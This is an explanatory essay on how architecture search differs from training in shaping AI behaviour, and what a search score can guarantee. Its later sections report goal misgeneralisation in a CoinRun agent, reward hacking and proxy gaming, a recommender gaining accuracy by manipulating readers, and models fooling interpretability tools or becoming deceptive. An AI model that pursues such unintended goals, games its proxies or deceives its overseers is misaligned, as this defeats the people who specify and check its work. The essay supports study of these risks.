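# Searching over architectures and searching over learned behaviour: why the difference matters for AI safety

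## What an architecture search chooses, and what training chooses

A neural network's behaviour depends on both its design and its training. For most of the field's history, people decided how many layers a network had and how they connected, and an optimisation procedure then adjusted the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until it did its task well. Automated searches now do part of the design. Neural architecture search looks for good network designs; other searches look for learning procedures, reward functions or whole AI agents. Predicting how such a system will behave, especially in untested situations, requires knowing which of its parts the search set and which came from training.

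### The parts of a learning system

Before a machine-learning system can do anything, a person or a program has to settle several things.

- The architecture is the fixed computation graph of a network: its layers, connections and operations, without the values of its weights.
- The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They need starting values, which usually come from a random draw or from an earlier round of training.
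- The data are the examples, or in reinforcement learning the experience, from which the network learns.
- The training objective is the loss or reward that the adjustments are meant to improve. For an image classifier it is commonly cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.
- The learning rule is the procedure that turns data or experience into changes of the weights. Usually it is a form of gradient descent: compute the loss on a batch of examples, work out for each weight which small change would lower that loss, move every weight a little that way, and repeat.
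- The scaffold matters only for agents built on language models. It is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that let it act over many steps.

Ordinary training changes none of these choices. It produces the final weights, and with them the learned behaviour, which is the trained system's mapping from inputs to outputs or actions, including on inputs that nobody scored. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) makes the same distinction in engineers' terms. Parameters (weights and related numbers called biases) are learned from the training data, while hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, stay fixed during training but strongly affect the result.

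Agents can be divided in a similar way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose network, coupled to a scaffold. The paper treats changing the weights and changing the scaffold as separate ways to improve an agent, and notes that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo.

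### Architecture search in three parts

*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem in terms of a search space, a dataset, a training pipeline and a budget of time or computation. The goal is to find the architecture with the highest validation accuracy after the pipeline has trained it on the dataset. Validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. In this definition, people supply the dataset and the pipeline, and the search does not change them.

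Architecture searches date from the late 1980s, but they became mainstream only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published one in 2017 that ran on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) sorted later methods by search space, search strategy and performance estimation strategy, and surveys since then have kept that scheme.

The search space is the set of candidates that a search can express. By White and colleagues' count, common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ architectures. In a popular design, people fix the outer skeleton of the network by hand and search only for a cell, a small graph of operations that repeats throughout the network. In a narrow space of hand-picked options, a search can easily find a good architecture but is unlikely to find a novel one. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues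 (2021) write in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for applications such as automated driving, that the search combines elements people defined in advance, and that the potential of those elements strongly limits what it can achieve.

The search strategy is the method for exploring the search space. An evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures, alters one (by adding a layer, say), trains the result and adds it to the population. A reinforcement-learning search trains a second network, the controller, to propose architectures, and rewards it according to how well they perform after training. Only the controller learns from this reward, while the candidate networks learn from their own training objective. Random sampling does surprisingly well. In one case study that Elsken and colleagues recount, it reached about 4% test error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark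 of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with about 3.5% for evolution and reinforcement learning.

Performance estimation gives each candidate architecture a score, which the search uses to rank it. The simplest method trains each candidate in full and tests it on validation data, which can take thousands of GPU-days. Faster methods train for a shorter time, use fewer or smaller images, or let many candidates share one set of weights. The resulting errors in the scores are tolerable as long as they don't change the ranking. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the faster method differs too much from full training.

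### Two nested problems

Write *A* for the search space and *a* for one architecture in it. Let *L* be the training objective, here a loss, and *S* the score. The search then tries to solve:

maximise S(w\*(a)) over all a in A,

where w\*(a) = the weights w that minimise L(w, a).

Architecture search is a form of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner loop trains one candidate architecture, and the outer loop compares trained candidates and proposes new ones. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, stress that the inner loop treats the outer loop's choices as fixed during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the more general case, in which the inner loop learns from the examples of one task and the outer loop learns from results across a set of tasks, though an architecture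 search often has only one task.

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) illustrates this interaction with a toy problem in which the "architecture" is a single number a and the network has a single weight w. The training loss is w² − 2aw + a², which equals (w − a)². The search chooses a to minimize the validation loss after training, which is aw − 2a + 1. Training sets w equal to a and reaches a loss of zero for any a, so all architectures have the same training loss after training. Substituting w = a into the validation loss gives (a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1. The search therefore ends at a = 1 and w = 1.

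If the outer loop could set w directly, it could lower the validation loss without limit. For example, a = 10 and w = −10 give a loss of −119. The architecture search cannot reach those values, because it can pick only among the results of the inner loop, and training would never leave w at −10 when a is 10.

*S* and *L* are different functions. *L* acts on the weights, through the learning rule, while *S* acts on the choice between architectures. They need not measure the same quantity, and even where both measure classification errors, they use different examples. *MnasNet* (2018) describes a search for image classifiers that run quickly on phones. Each candidate's score was its accuracy multiplied by (*t*/*T*)^−0.07, where *t* was the time a real Pixel phone took to process an image and *T* was a target time. Doubling the time lowers a candidate's score by about 5%, so a network that is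 twice as slow has to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. The candidates themselves were trained only to classify images. Including speed in that training could not have helped much, because running time depends mainly on which operations a network performs and very little on the values of its weights. The search sampled about 8,000 candidates, trained each for five passes through the data, and fully trained the best 15.

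Shukla and colleagues point out that a single architecture can have several equally good sets of weights w\*(a), and that the starting weights or the random seed can determine which one training reaches. In theory, the formula uses the set with the best validation loss, but a real search usually trains one network per architecture and scores that.

Full inner training also takes a lot of compute, so faster methods interleave the loops. DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the choice between operations with adjustable mixing proportions. It then alternates between a gradient step on the proportions, using validation data, and a gradient step on the weights, using training data. At the end it keeps the strongest operations and discards the weights, and the chosen architecture is trained again from random weights. Liu and colleagues found a cell on CIFAR-10, where it reached 2.76%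 test error. They then reused the cell's graph, but not its weights, on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the newly trained network had 26.7% error.

### Three candidates and one ranking

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, trained every architecture in a small search space, so anyone can look up how a search in it would turn out. The architectures differ only in their cell, which has six connections. Each connection uses one of five operations: drop the connection, pass the signal on unchanged (a skip connection), average neighbouring values, or apply a 1×1 or 3×3 convolution. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. All of them were trained in the same outer skeleton, on the same 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with cross-entropy loss and 200 passes through the data. Three of the candidates scored as follows.

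| Cell | Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Skip connections everywhere | 39.77% |
| ResNet, a classic human design | 90.83% |
| Best cell in the space | 91.61% |

A search that ranks these three by validation accuracy picks the cell that scored 91.61%. It classifies roughly 195 more of the 25,000 validation images correctly than ResNet does. The all-skip cell does so badly because it can only pass on a fixed multiple of its input, so only the few trainable layers outside the cells can learn.

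The search has now chosen the operation on each of the six connections, but it has not set any of the weights in the network that will be deployed. The labels, not the search, determine through the loss what counts as a ship or a frog. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training and validation data, the search would still rank the cells in the same order and pick the same one, apart from random variation, but the resulting network would classify cats as dogs.

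Dong and Yang's results show that the same cell can become different networks through training. They trained each architecture with several random seeds and on two further datasets. The ResNet cell reached 70.42% validation accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 44.53% on a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures with 120 classes.

The accuracies also reflect the training pipeline, so any ranking of architectures is relative to how they were trained. Elsken and colleagues note that data augmentation, learning-rate schedules and regularisation all affect accuracy, and think it conceivable that improvements in these matter more than the architectures that searches find. Dong and Yang concede that using one set of training settings for all 15,625 cells may disadvantage some of them.

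### Inductive bias

Many different functions fit any finite set of examples equally well, so the examples alone never determine which function a learner learns. Inductive bias is everything besides the data that influences the result, and an architecture search chooses part of it.

A 3×3 convolution computes each output value from a patch of nine neighbouring pixels, using the same nine weights at every position in the image. A fully connected layer between two grids of 32×32 values has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, 1,048,576 in all. With suitable weights, the fully connected layer can compute anything the convolution can, but the two differ in what they learn easily. Convolution favours local patterns such as edges, and once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere in the image. The fully connected layer has to learn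 from the data that neighbouring pixels are related, and has to learn the edge separately at each position. Trained on the same photographs, the two will tend to learn different solutions.

Architecture is only one source of such bias; the starting weights, the learning rule and the regularisation also contribute. Hospedales and colleagues describe a long-standing view that "learning to learn", a field that overlaps with architecture search, is a search for the inductive bias that best suits a family of problems. They also warn that an outer loop can overfit. A bias tuned on a few tasks may restrict the learner so closely to solutions of those tasks that it does poorly on new ones.

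### From weights to code

The *a* in the nested formula need not be an architecture. By 2020, Hospedales and colleagues had listed outer loops that chose the starting weights, the learning rule, the loss function, the training images or their labels, the simulator that generates training data, and optimisers written as readable code.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, describe the recent history as a widening of the search. In the 2010s it ran over weights only, while architecture, data, objective, update rule and code stayed mostly fixed. Since then it has spread to all of them. They sort current approaches by what each one learns:

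- classic training, such as gradient descent on a fixed dataset: the weights;
- training on self-generated answers or self-made tasks: the weights and the data;
- training on a model's own judgements of its work: the weights, the data and the objective;
- modification of a system's own algorithm or architecture, where they place neural architecture search: the weights, the objective, the architecture and the code;
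- recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own more capable successors, and which they class as still theoretical: everything above.

Searches over agents also cover the scaffold. *SIA* (2026) presents a system that rewrites an agent's scaffold until the gains level off, then updates the weights of the model inside it. The paper contrasts this with Hyperagents, an earlier system that keeps the weights fixed but can also revise the rules by which one agent edits another.

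## The argument that architecture search leaves behaviour to training

One argument for treating architecture search as comparatively safe starts from the premise that the search chooses the architecture and training determines the behaviour.

1. An architecture fixes a family of functions and a preference among them, but not one function.
2. The weights pick one function from the family, and the data and the training objective determine the weights.
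3. People set both the training objective and the score by which the search ranks its candidates.
4. So the search can add no aim of its own.

An aim here means a tendency to bring about a certain kind of outcome across many situations. A chess program that steers most positions towards a win has an aim in this sense, whether or not it experiences anything.

To make the family of functions exact, write f(x; a, w) for the output of a network with architecture a and weights w on the input x. The architecture then gives the family

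F(a) = all functions f(·; a, w), for every possible setting of w.

Members of one family can behave in opposite ways. The classifier that learned from swapped "cat" and "dog" labels belongs to the same family as the ordinary one. If the last layer has one row of weights per class, swapping the "cat" and "dog" rows turns either classifier into the other. Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random in the same way for every row, so the architecture doesn't favour either classifier, and the labels determine which one training produces. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, if engineers train one architecture twice and multiply every reward by −1 the second time, the second agent learns to seek what the first learned to avoid.

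The choice of architecture matters when the training data allow more than one solution. Suppose every ship in the training photographs floats on water. A network could achieve a low loss by recognising either the ships' hulls or the water around them. One architecture may be more likely to learn hulls and another water, so a search that picks between them can affect which one the network learns. If the validation photographs also show ships on water, the score will be the same either way.

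The step from the premises to "no aim of its own" therefore needs a narrow reading. The search always ends at a member of the set

T = all functions f(·; a, w\*(a)), for every a in the search space A,

where w\*(a) stands, as before, for the weights that training reaches. Every function in T came out of a training process that people set up, and the search cannot leave T. But it can choose within T, and some members may have worse aims than others.

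### A reassuring conclusion and a deflationary one

People can take reassurance from this argument, concluding that an architecture search cannot insert bad goals into a system. They can also conclude that a high score in such a search is no evidence about the system's goals.

The reassuring conclusion is about what the search can cause, and the deflationary one is about what its score is evidence of, so either can hold without the other. If engineers choose among trained networks by speed alone, their choice can install any behaviour that occurs in the collection. The reassuring conclusion then fails, but the deflationary one holds because the speed ranking is no evidence about goals. If the score in an ordinary architecture search includes a test of how often the trained model gives dangerous instructions, the score becomes evidence about behaviour, but the search gains no power to insert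 goals.

Both conclusions should also be narrower. The example of the ships shows that the search can influence which of several solutions a network learns. A high validation accuracy, such as that of the best cell in NAS-Bench-201, is good evidence of how a network will handle similar images but weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones. That cell's small lead over ResNet adds almost no evidence about what either network would do on other kinds of images.

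If both qualified conclusions hold, architecture search adds little danger, but it does not detect or remove any danger in the data or the training objective. A better architecture may even make a badly chosen objective more harmful, because the resulting system pursues it more competently.

### Who sets the objectives

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) builds a wider safety case on the idea that people set objectives. He proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a task limited in space, time and scope. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. He argues that designing a system for such a task, with given machines and limited time, is also a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does the designing. In his worked engineering example, no component has the task of optimising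 its own structure or steering the state of the world.

Drexler also distinguishes three roles for people in automated research. People who participate work inside the loop and may slow it down. Those who guide the research set its objectives and assess its results, and those who monitor it watch for things like information flows and resource use, ready to step in. Guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the loop. He concludes that automated improvement of basic AI technology could be "open-ended, recursive, and fast, yet non-problematic", while deployed applications need careful management.

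This division differs from the one between architecture and learned behaviour, because Drexler counts architectures, algorithms and training methods as basic technology. His argument would apply equally to a search over learning rules and a search over architectures. He did observe that people had to define the search space for automated searches, and he expected new search spaces to depend on human insight for some time.

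Drexler also argues that strong optimisation narrows a system. If the objective penalises resource use, optimisation will remove abilities that the task does not need, just as optimising a car for racing removes its ability to carry a load of passengers. Architecture search gives this argument only limited support, because a penalty on running time, like the one in MnasNet's score, favours faster networks without determining what their weights learn. Drexler also expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a single language model now translates, writes code and plans routes.

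Humans can control the objective and still choose a bad one. Drexler gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. An architecture search for XiaoIce would satisfy every premise of the argument but favour networks better at holding people's attention.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a research programme that would also automate the choice of training objectives. An AI-generating algorithm learns to produce general AI by searching over architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which agents learn. Generating an environment includes generating the reward function that defines success in it, so people would no longer set the training objective. They would still have to score the environments, and Clune calls the right score an open question. His favourite candidate rewards an environment if agents trained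 in earlier environments master it faster than untrained agents do and still have something to learn there, regardless of what they learn to do.

His early demonstration, POET, was only partial, because it generated new obstacle courses for simulated robots but never changed their task of crossing the course quickly. It kept a new course if it was neither too hard for all the robots nor too easy for any of them.

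Clune thinks that the values of an AI from such a programme are less likely to match human values, and that its makers have less control than engineers who build a system piece by piece. Much of his concern is about incentives. Agents that compete for survival in a simulated world might become violent or deceptive because those traits help them win, and the researchers might not realise they had set up such a contest. He still favours the research, partly because he expects someone to pursue it if it is the fastest route to general AI. His warnings are about the programme as a whole, and he does not say that architecture search alone poses these risks, which fits the view that the main danger comes from the objectives.

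### What an outer loop designs

Biological evolution is the usual example of an outer loop that produced something with aims of its own. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arise in that way. He defines the analogy as having three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. Architecture search doesn't fit the analogy because its outer algorithm does little of the design work. Byrnes says it adjusts a handful of legible settings in code written by people, who still know how the learner learns.

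He prefers another comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the program code, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained agent. Engineers then take the role of evolution. He expects this to continue because automated search suits algorithms that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles.

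Byrnes also claimed in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, rather than through an automated search over algorithms. Drexler had already cited a search that found improved versions of gradient descent. Byrnes would probably class that work as tuning, since he puts most meta-learning in the same category as architecture search, and he allowed for exceptions that had not led to leading results. His argument is a forecast about how people will build AGI. He writes that he has no idea whether human design or automated search would make safe AGI easier, and he expects that on both routes it will be very difficult to give the trained system the intended goals. He therefore supports the premise that an architecture search leaves most of the design to others, but he does not draw the reassuring conclusion from it.

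In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope (2022) argues that we can learn more about how values arise from human learning processes and reward circuitry than from evolution. On this view, evolution shaped how people learn, including what they find rewarding, and experience then produced each person's values. An architecture search, unlike evolution, leaves the rewards unchanged.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, turns this into an argument about AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods for keeping them aligned stop working. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates. Then the person dies, most of the learning is lost, and evolution takes one small step. He argues that developers who train one large model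 don't follow this process, so evolution is not evidence that a sharp left turn will happen.

Architecture search resembles evolution in this respect. It trains each candidate from scratch, scores it and usually discards the weights. In NAS-Bench-201, a network processed five million images, counting repeats, for each score. Pope recognises architecture search as a two-level process, but thinks it is too inefficient for anyone to put vastly more into the inner loop than into the outer one. He also says the gap between genetic fitness and human values is an easily predicted result of evolution's two-level process. If he is right, leaving behaviour to learning does not by itself make a system safe. In architecture search, safety has to come from the training objective that people write and from how well training instils it.

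### Understanding a design and understanding a trained network

The deflationary conclusion has a counterpart in a debate about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) reported that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped better tools would let engineers design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error. In the comments, Olah called architecture search a formidable competitor to such principled design.

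Steven Byrnes replied that understanding the weights and activations of one trained model is different from understanding why a certain architecture, learning algorithm and settings work well for an application. He thought the first was great for safety, while the second did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. Architecture search, he said, belongs with the second. By the same reasoning, a researcher could fully explain why the best cell in a search space beats the others and still not know what a particular network with that cell had learned.

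Olah answered that knowledge of trained models might lead to better designs. Most experiments show only whether the loss went up or down, which he estimated as one or two bits of feedback. Looking inside the model could provide orders of magnitude more. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a cluster of neurons in one place detects three-dimensional curvature, so an engineer might add neurons there to help the network handle curvature better. Olah conceded that someone else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other tweaks.

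If such inspection became part of the score, the search would rank networks partly by what they had learned, which would weaken the conclusion that architecture search leaves behaviour to training. Hubinger's post quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors about a related use of these tools in training, where a model optimised to look right in the researchers' interface may fool them.

### Counting the bits

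Another way to compare the search with training is to measure how much information each contributes. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Picking one item from a fixed list of N conveys at most log₂ N bits.

One search tested 1,773 architectures proposed by language models. If the list had been fixed in advance, choosing a winner from it would have conveyed at most log₂ 1,773, or about 10.8 bits. Choosing one of the 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201 conveys at most 13.9 bits, and choosing from a space of 10²⁰ architectures conveys at most 66.4 bits.

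The training data carry far more information than the choice of a cell. Each label in a ten-class dataset carries up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the 25,000 training labels in NAS-Bench-201 carry up to 83,000 bits, about 6,000 times as much. The images carry even more. A network with a million 32-bit weights can store 32 million bits, although much of that capacity may hold nothing useful.

Byrnes uses a biological version of this comparison. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte and the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so almost all of what a person knows must come from learning. He later added the correction that the number of synapses does not measure stored information, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still thinks the conclusion holds under very conservative assumptions. For AI, he expects that an outer loop whose trials each took weeks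 or months would collect only dozens of bits, enough to tune settings within a human design. By contrast, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes.

Researchers disagree about how much a design has to contain before training starts. According to *Transparency and AGI safety*, OpenAI appears to believe that training can produce transformative AI from models that start with relatively few bits of specification, such as networks with random weights. Many academics, especially those with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science, expect that engineers will have to build in a lot of inductive bias. If the academics are right, a search that replaced the engineers would have to supply much more than a few dozen bits.

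The figure of 10.8 bits also holds only if someone wrote the list before the first test. Most searches use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and can reach a design that nobody listed in advance. If each test yields b useful bits, the final design can depend on up to n × b bits after n tests. At Olah's estimate of one or two bits per experiment, 1,773 tests would yield between 1,773 and 3,546 bits. The size of the search space sets a separate ceiling, so a search in NAS-Bench-201 can never convey more than 13.9 bits, however long it runs. A search over free-form code has a much higher ceiling. Even so, 3,546 bits is only 443 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

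A larger omission is what the candidates contained before testing. A program of 5,000 characters takes up to 40,000 bits to write down at eight bits per character, and picking it out of 1,773 such programs adds 10.8 bits. When engineers write the programs or define the search space, that content comes from people. When a language model writes the programs, it comes from that model's own training, which the candidates' training objective does not influence. Candidates can be rejected on their scores, but the score does not determine everything in the winning program.

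The number of bits a search can choose limits how much detail it can write into a system, but even a few bits can have large effects. One bit determines whether a system has a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Drexler treats separating memory from task performance as a means of control, and points out that a system cannot use information it never receives. A search free to add one connection might undo either safeguard. One bit is also enough to decide between hulls and water if training leaves that open.

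### Where wider searches strain the premises

Each wider or unusual kind of search puts a particular part of the argument under strain.

- **Architectures that work without training:** the design itself produces useful behaviour, which conflicts with the premise that trained weights pick the function.
- **Architectures written by language models:** free-form code can contain fixed numbers and rules, so it may settle much more than a family of functions.
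- **Learning rules:** a rule that came out of a search may change the weights in ways that do not serve the training objective, and then the data and the objective no longer determine the weights as the argument assumes.
- **Training procedures:** a search that may alter the loss takes part of the training objective out of human hands.
- **Reward functions:** the search writes the training objective itself, and people set only the score.
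- **Whole agents:** new prompts, tools and code change what an agent does while its weights stay the same, so the premise that weights pick the function no longer covers the whole system.

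## What a score can guarantee about the system it selects

An automated search keeps the candidates with the best scores, so anyone who relies on its results needs to know what a high score guarantees. A score bounds a system, for a stated property and range of inputs, if a high score guarantees that property there. People can mean claims of very different strength by this:

- On the scored inputs: the system performs well on the examples that produced its score.
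- On similar inputs: it performs about as well on new examples from the same source.
- Everywhere: it behaves acceptably on every input it will meet, and gets its results by acceptable means.

### A recommender scored on click prediction

Suppose a news site wants a network that predicts whether a reader will click on a recommended article. Engineers set aside 10,000 recommendations from an old log, train candidate networks on the rest, and score each by the share of the 10,000 outcomes it predicts correctly. The best network scores 92%.

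On the scored inputs, the score guarantees only that the network got 9,200 of its 10,000 predictions right. It does not show how the 800 errors are distributed, so they might all concern readers over 70. It also does not measure whether anyone was glad to have read the article.

For inputs similar to the test examples, a score gives a statistical guarantee. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on held-out data as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives the margin of error. For one network fixed in advance, the true accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the score, with 95% confidence. A search needs a wider margin because it tests many networks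 on the same examples and keeps the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck. Covering 15,625 candidates at once, the number of cells in NAS-Bench-201, takes a margin of 2.6 points.

That is still a useful guarantee, but it is of little use for judging small differences between candidates. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT-base, a language model, on one small task. The runs in the top 15% on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09%. The guarantee also fails if test examples leak into the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores for language models remain useful evidence, but that their meaning depends partly on whether such leaks occurred. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which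 only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Neither guarantee covers every input. The log contains only articles that the old recommender showed. One network might predict clicks from a reader's interest in the topic, and another from the emotional tone of the headline. If the interesting articles in the log also had emotional headlines, both networks could score 92%. Their predictions would differ once publishers put emotional headlines on dull articles.

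The score doesn't show how a system achieves its result either. A network might predict clicks by working out which readers are ill or in debt, and its accuracy would not reveal this. Once it chooses what people read, it could also gain accuracy by making them more predictable, if its training procedure gives it an incentive to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general property of scores, which give many different behaviours the same value. For example, a flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

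### Many networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases in which the data favour a bad solution. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so the most accurate network had to use them. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the top-scoring networks may behave as intended, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the others.

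Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population that is infectious at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second.

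To test for the same problem in deep learning, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
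| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two networks chosen at random disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of ObjectNet images. A larger model with more training data was more accurate on all these tests, but its copies also varied much more on some corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

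McCoy, Min and Linzen found an even wider spread on a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), they trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

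Many of the copies had apparently learned a shortcut, answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second uses only words from the first. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Ranking all 100 by their ordinary test scores would have given a search almost no basis for choosing between the groups.

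The argument does not depend on these networks being small by today's standards. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot sufficiently assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

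They add that training may miss the intended solution even when the data make it the single best one. Their evidence comes from the theory of Bayesian inference, which weighs how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is. Suppose a simple shortcut has an average loss that is higher than the intended solution's by Δℓ, and a complexity that is lower by Δλ. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, inference favours the shortcut as long as

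n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ.

If Δℓ is 0.001 and Δλ is 5, the shortcut wins until there are about 54,500 examples.

Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this shows only that the failure is possible. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which training did approach a simpler solution before a more complex one. The simpler solution generalised while the more complex one memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity can also help. They acknowledge the view that empirical methods may continue to be enough without a theory. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures.

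### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Networks with equal scores can also differ in their aims. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study systems that received correct feedback in training but competently pursue an unintended goal in a new situation. They exclude systems that simply lose their abilities in the new situation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still went to the end and generally ignored the coin.

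*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, and the trained agent's small lead may reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any pursuit of the coin.

The reward in this experiment matched exactly what the designers wanted. But an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right earn the same reward on every level where the coin is at the end, so testing on more of these levels would not tell them apart. The architecture-search argument relies on people setting both the training objective and the score, and here they could set both correctly and still get an agent with the wrong goal.

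Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5% of those levels, it loses only about 0.9% of its total reward. Training can respond to a difference that small over millions of steps, but a search that compares finished agents on a few hundred levels could easily miss it.

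### When improving a proxy can never hurt

Training and search often optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

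J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use. In a trivial pair, one reward function rates every policy the same. In an equivalent pair, both functions put the policies in the same order, so the proxy already contains the whole true ranking. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), every unhackable pair is trivial or equivalent. The same is true if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because the theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it.

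A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. A set of policies with room to move in every direction always allows such a change.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. The true reward is 1 point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The robot can clean any combination of rooms, which gives eight policies. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen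 loses at most 1 point, so the true total cannot fall.

Suppose the robot can now clean each room with some probability, and it switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half of the time and nothing otherwise. The proxy reward, which counts the attic and bedroom, rises from 0 to 0.5, but the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. So the proxy that was safe for the eight fixed policies becomes hackable once the robot can randomise.

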